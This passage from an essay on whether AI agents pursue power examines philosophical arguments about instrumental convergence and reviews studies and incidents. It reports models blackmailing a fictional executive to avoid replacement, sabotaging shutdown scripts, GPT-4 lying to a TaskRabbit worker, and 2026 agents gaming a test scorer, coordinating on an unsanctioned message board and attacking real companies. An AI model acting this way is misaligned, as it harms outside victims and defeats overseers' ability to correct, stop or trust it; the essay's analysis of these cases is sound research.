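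Thorstad's most important objection is that an agent may be unlikely to acquire the rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a value function that favors robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with it, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made that unlikely. Training might likewise make some rearranged goals unlikely for an AI, and the theorem doesn't model training. The 3/8 example illustrates the same point with numbers.

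Gallow asks what would follow if an AI's desires were random. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence, Sia, whose desires don't favor any outcome in advance. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. In a sequence of decisions, he finds that Sia tends to favor plans that leave less to chance and choices that allow more choices later. In many cases it also tends to keep its desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and later choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that settles the choice now. If the values of the three resulting outcomes come from the same distribution, Sia will prefer to keep its desires two times in three.

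Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more later choices, so if Sia's desires are random, it will tend to prefer roulette. But the example depends on the safe option ending the game. In most situations, Sia has to stay alive to have later choices, so the bias Gallow accepts would usually favor survival.

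Gallow is more convincing when he separates, as Thorstad does, what would be useful to have from what is worth the cost of pursuing. Some people reply that power would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so they are already assuming something about what Sia wants. He also calls it "an illicit form of anthropomorphism" to judge the thesis by the few desires that happen to come to mind.

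This is a better-aimed version of the complaint, which Bales and colleagues attribute to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that instrumental convergence seems plausible because people anthropomorphize. Guessing what a machine would sacrifice for its goal may well involve some human psychology, even though giving it the goal doesn't require any. Bales and colleagues add that Gallow's negative results are also limited, because they assume random desires, and developers don't pick an AI's goals at random.

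The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He uses a more general model than Turner's to show that power is useful for most randomly generated goals. He also proves that we often can't use this to predict what an agent will do, because in many situations neither option gives more power in a sense that holds across goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid random goals by deriving the direction of the incentive from assumptions about an agent's persistence. It concedes to Gallow that a direction without a size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

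### Why people don't take over the world

Grace wants some good romance, but she doesn't think taking over the universe is the best way to get it. World domination might help a little if it took no effort or resources, but it would be extremely difficult and take a great deal of both. This is why she made the remark Mitchell quoted, that the idea is laughable for almost any human goal. If power's usefulness were enough to make agents seize it, people would behave very differently.

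One answer is that human aims are limited. A robot with a 95 percent chance of delivering a coffee can raise that chance by at most five percentage points by gaining power, and it would lose time doing so. In a similar case from Gallow, Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay the milk. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible is different, because more resources would always let it make more. Limited aims are less reassuring if the agent loses nothing by gathering power. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips also has a limited aim, but it has no deadline and no other use for its time.

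The other answer is that humans have limited ability. A takeover might be worthwhile for an AI that could easily defeat everyone else, even if it would not be for a person. Tarsney's results support this. He finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, a chance no single human has. Grace accepts that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI, but asks whether it would be so much easier that it would go from being laughable to being obviously the best move. She regards that as an empirical question, and still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

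Together, the two answers explain why human restraint is weak evidence about a superintelligence with unlimited aims. Giving them also means conceding a lot to Grace, because the argument then applies only to goals that would benefit from vast resources, held by agents that can easily get those resources, rather than to almost any goal.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a similar restriction in their reply to critics of their paper on how humanity might survive AI. Citing Gallow and Tarsney, they say the exact force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation, and they propose to strengthen the argument with assumptions about the world an AI will live in. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take what those systems produce, and frustrate most of their goals. Under those conditions, an AI's desire for self-preservation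 would be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

This doesn't require the AI to resent its treatment, as a mistreated worker might. For the coffee robot, a higher chance of interruption makes disabling the switch more worthwhile. But each added assumption needs its own evidence. Cappelen and colleagues estimate separately how likely an AI is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely catastrophe is if both happen. They need the argument only to lower the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points, a much more modest use of it than Bostrom's.

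### The part of Mitchell's objection that survives

Mitchell's charge of anthropomorphism fails against the argument that self-preservation follows from having a goal, because that argument requires a goal and a planner but no human drive. But when she says that these systems don't want anything, she also raises the question of whether AI systems will have stable, far-reaching goals at all, which the argument can't settle.

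At the start of his paper, Gallow asks why a machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. He calls the worry fair, then assumes for the sake of argument that Sia has desires. Bales and colleagues report that experts disagree on this question. Carlsmith thinks goals are so useful for complex tasks that people will build them into AI systems or training will produce them. The researcher Eric Drexler thinks advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind is possible and desirable.

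Economic pressure favors AI systems with goals, up to a point. Grace notes that a system with a goal can work out for itself what needs doing, so its owner doesn't have to. But owners don't want a system that pursues the goal regardless of the consequences, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to favor systems less single-minded than Bostrom's maximizer.

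Training could make AI systems either more or less goal-directed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that systems with human-level general abilities will probably develop broad goals that their developers didn't intend. It argues that training could reinforce those goals, because a system that expects penalties for bad behavior will behave well until it is deployed. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) observes that language models learned mostly by imitating human text and don't seem to maximize anything. It adds that newer reasoning models are also rewarded for correct answers during training, which may bring back the single-minded optimization the older arguments described.

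An agent would want to take over the world only if it had a goal that lasts for years and keeps benefiting from more resources. Grace points out that a player who cares only about winning its current timed chess game has no use for such a plan. A much more limited goal can give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. For example, a robot whose only goal is to deliver a coffee in the next five minutes has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off during that time.

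## What the behaviour of AI systems shows

In 2025, researchers began to report that some language models, when given a task and threatened with shutdown, interfered with the shutdown, somewhat like Russell's coffee robot. There are three main explanations. The models may have a drive to survive. They may protect themselves only to finish the task, as Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell would predict. Or they may be imitating human writing, which is full of machines that resist being turned off.

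These explanations predict different behaviour. If a model has a drive to survive, it should protect itself even when surviving does not help with its task. If it protects itself only as a means to completing the task, it should stop once the task no longer depends on its survival. If it is role-playing, its behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles a familiar story and on which character it is playing. But the explanations can overlap, because a model playing a character with a goal may reason just as an agent with that goal would.

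### The worker and the CAPTCHA

A story in OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 shaped much of the early discussion. According to the report, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 lied. The essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes a book passage that calls this perhaps the "most frightening" of the behaviors OpenAI disclosed.

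*The TaskRabbit example*, an account by the testers at ARC Evals, supports Mitchell's complaint that press reports left out how much people had helped. The testers told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and instructed it to hire a person. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a debit card and the fake name Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described the results in text. When another CAPTCHA blocked it, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve it. The plan failed because the last CAPTCHA expired before GPT-4 could submit the answer.

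But nobody told GPT-4 to lie. When the worker asked the question, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment. The lie had nothing to do with survival. It helped with the assigned task and also suited the part of Mary Brown, so the episode doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right.

Mitchell's correction was fair for the system of 2023, but her description of a passive tool that people lead from step to step no longer fits the agents of 2026. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person intervened between the model's actions.

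### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where each model could read the company's email and send messages on its own. In the blackmail scenario, the model was an AI called Alex with the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was changing direction and planned to replace Alex, and that the executive responsible was having an affair.

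Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

Lynch and colleagues then separated the two pressures on the model. In some versions, the company threatened to replace the model but did not oppose its goal. In others, the company's plans conflicted with the goal but nobody threatened the model. A chart from the study, reproduced in Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), marks a problem in every version except those with neither a threat nor a conflict.

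Each of the simpler explanations fits only one of the two results. A drive to survive can't explain why models acted against a company that wasn't threatening them. Pursuit of the goal explains that well, but it has trouble explaining why they acted when the threat of replacement was the only trigger, particularly where the researchers told the model that its replacement would share its goal. On Bostrom's view, an agent in that position has little reason to object. The model might doubt that its successor would do the job as well, but that seems a weak reason for blackmail. Role-play can explain both results, because a machine about to be replaced and a loyal servant betrayed by its company are both familiar characters.

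Another result seems to count against role-play. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. If the model were playing along with an obvious fiction, we might expect the opposite. But the difference doesn't show that it blackmailed because it believed the threat was real. A model that had learned to behave well in tests would produce the same difference, and so would one whose remark about testing made it stop playing the role.

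The scenario was also very artificial. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said the point of the exercise was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular. The study was well suited to that purpose, and it shows that models from every developer tested could produce this behavior. But a rate of 96 percent in a scenario built to corner the model is weak evidence of how often anything similar would happen in an ordinary office.

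### Mitchell's explanation

In *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, her last column for Science's Expert Voices series, Mitchell (2025) traced chatbot misbehavior to two parts of training, without assuming that models fear shutdown or are determined to reach a goal. The first is the enormous body of human text from which models learn to produce language that suits a role. Users already take advantage of this, for example by telling a model that it is the chief financial officer of a fast-growing company before asking it to analyze accounts. The testers had likewise assigned the model the role of Alex, presented it with a threat to its goal, and given it plenty of hints that it could use blackmail. AI systems attacking humans to protect themselves is a common plot in science fiction, so it would be natural for the model to continue it.

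Mitchell also cited a warning in Anthropic's own report that the prompts packed a lot of important information close together, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The name comes from the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage should eventually go off. Similarly, a model that has just read about an affair may be inclined to use it.

The other part of the explanation is training on human feedback. People tend to prefer polite, encouraging answers that agree with them, so models learn to flatter, and may invent results when they can't do what a user asked. This explains why ChatGPT told a writer it had read essays that it couldn't open, but it doesn't explain blackmail, because few people would rate that highly.

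Mitchell added that the testers had told Alex to keep analyzing how its situation affected its ability to pursue its goal. This instruction comes close to asking for the reasoning that the argument from instrumental goals predicts. It makes the blackmail less surprising, but a company might give a real agent a similar instruction.

In September 2025, Mitchell replied to the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman in an essay called *Magical Thinking on AI*. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she wrote that training data could explain his examples, which included chatbots pursuing hidden agendas, and that others had already debunked them. A month later, in Nature's feature *AI models that lie, cheat and plot murder*, she said of a model that she didn't think it had a self, but that it "can act like it does".

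Mitchell concedes more in that remark than she seems to. If a model can send email and acts as though it had a self to protect, its blackmail harms the victim just as much whether or not it has a self. Mitchell doesn't deny this. In the Science column she warned that the move towards agents could expose more misbehaviour, said no effective remedy yet existed, and sided with researchers who think nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. On policy she is stricter than many people who take instrumental convergence seriously.

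### Chimpanzees and a clever horse

Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticized the methods of this research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025). They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had often read human abilities into the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same problems in the AI research and asked for proper control conditions and more careful use of words such as "wants" and "believes".

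Mitchell makes the same complaint using the example of Clever Hans, which she described to Quanta Magazine. Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reading people's faces.

The criticism doesn't favour role-play over the other explanations. Role-play is also a hypothesis about why a model acts as it does, and it needs controls as much as the others. It can be fitted to almost any behaviour, since human writing contains a story to match almost anything a model might do.

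### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a control of this kind on a simpler experiment in 2025. It gave models a series of easy math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, and another OpenAI model, codex-mini, did so in 12.

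There was no affair here and hardly any story, so there was less to prompt role-play. There was a task, though, and shutting down meant leaving it unfinished.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They noticed that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had not been told which took priority. When they repeated the experiment with a sentence stating that allowing the shutdown came first, even if it left problems unsolved, resistance fell to zero.

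This is strong evidence against a drive to survive in those models, because a real drive shouldn't disappear when someone clarifies an instruction. It weakens the argument from instrumental goals much less, because a coffee robot told that obeying its off switch matters more than coffee has no reason to disable the switch. The reply does show that such a robot can be easy to make.

In a larger study published that September, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Palisade's researchers tested 13 models and found that some still sabotaged the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to interfere, in some conditions as often as 97 percent of the time. The rate depended on how clearly and strongly the researchers worded the instruction. Oddly, models were less likely to obey it when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. The models also resisted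 more when the researchers told them that they would never run again.

That last finding is hard to explain as pursuit of the task, since the math problems go unfinished whether or not the model runs again later. It could reflect a weak survival drive. It is also consistent with role-play, because "you will never run again" makes a routine computing exercise resemble a story about a character facing death.

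### Training on principles and stories

If role-play causes the misbehavior, changing the stories a model has learned should change how it behaves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic, mostly by retraining two older Claude models. They now think the blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training was ordinary chat, so when a model acted alone with access to tools, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned AIs behave in such stories.

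One of their tests supports this directly. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. The task and the temptation were the same, so neither a survival drive nor the pursuit of a goal would explain the difference. However, the model still misbehaved fairly often when that AI was called Claude.

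Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behaved admirably. Many of the stories described only difficult conversations, and they weren't about blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories and on documents about the constitution that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests lowered its average rate of misbehavior surprisingly little, from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set, in which the AI only advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

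The name test and the stories support the imitation account better than any evidence available to Mitchell in 2025. The advice result fits that account less well, because those conversations contain no threatened machine and no new role for the model to copy. The model seems to have learned from them to weigh other things against its goal, which would also restrain an agent that really had a goal. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand which features of the stories matter.

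Their samples of the models' output suggest that the two accounts are compatible. Before the new training, a typical model that resorted to blackmail reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests, that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, and that it therefore had to act. This is almost exactly the coffee robot's argument. The model may have picked up the argument from science fiction, but it still followed it to the same conclusion. Role-play would then explain where the reasoning came from, and instrumental convergence would explain why it led to self-preservation.

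The results partly support and partly count against Mitchell's older claim that a machine's values would come from a social and cultural upbringing. Better stories did make the models behave better. But the models that blackmailed people had also been trained on an enormous share of human culture, and they learned from it, among other things, how a villainous computer behaves.

### The incidents of 2026

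Kutasov and colleagues said their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat for rewards where its training encourages cheating. Two months later, in July 2026, that kind of behavior caused damage when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on the test, then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept the results. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation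 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive METR reconstructed was to understand how the scorer worked.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In four incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to solve the exercise even when this could do harm, and to biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence to justify continuing. It found no sign of "goals beyond the assigned task", and in some cases the models tried to stop the task.

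Anthropic also took back its July claim that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but when researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly behaved the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same caution applies to the blackmail study, because its comparison between "real" and "test" runs rests entirely on what the model said.

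None of this looks like a wish to survive, but the incidents were a poor test for one, since nobody seems to have threatened to shut these agents down. They are better evidence about the other instrumental goals. Mythos 5 tried to get money because it needed some for its exercise, much as Omohundro's chess robot might. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* cites OpenAI's researchers as saying that when the company deleted the message board, the agents built another and went back to collaborating. They protected a resource that was useful for the task without anyone first having to give them a humanlike desire for power.

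Mitchell responded in the same article, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She connected the incidents to reward hacking, an old problem in machine learning in which a system finds a shortcut that technically meets its goal but isn't what its designers intended. In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind these events, and the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

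Mitchell is right that people chose the task, built the test environments and failed to watch them properly. But "it hacks" omits that the targets included outside companies, which the people who set the exercises hadn't asked it to attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, told Scientific American that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorized routes when those routes looked useful. He pointed out that the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this and still can't.

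For defenders of the power-seeking argument, the main lesson is that an agent can cause damage without an agenda of its own. A company whose systems it breaks into suffers the same harm whether the agent wanted to live, wanted a high score or wanted nothing at all. The incidents support their claim that ordinary tasks can lead to dangerous subgoals, but not the further claim that such agents would try to disempower humanity, since these agents stayed focused on narrow exercises.

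The motive does matter for deciding what to do next. An agent that is reckless about its task may stop if someone makes the limits clear, whereas an agent determined to survive would have a reason to ignore them. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Newer models are more careful, but not reliably so. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and its successors did so in roughly 30 percent.
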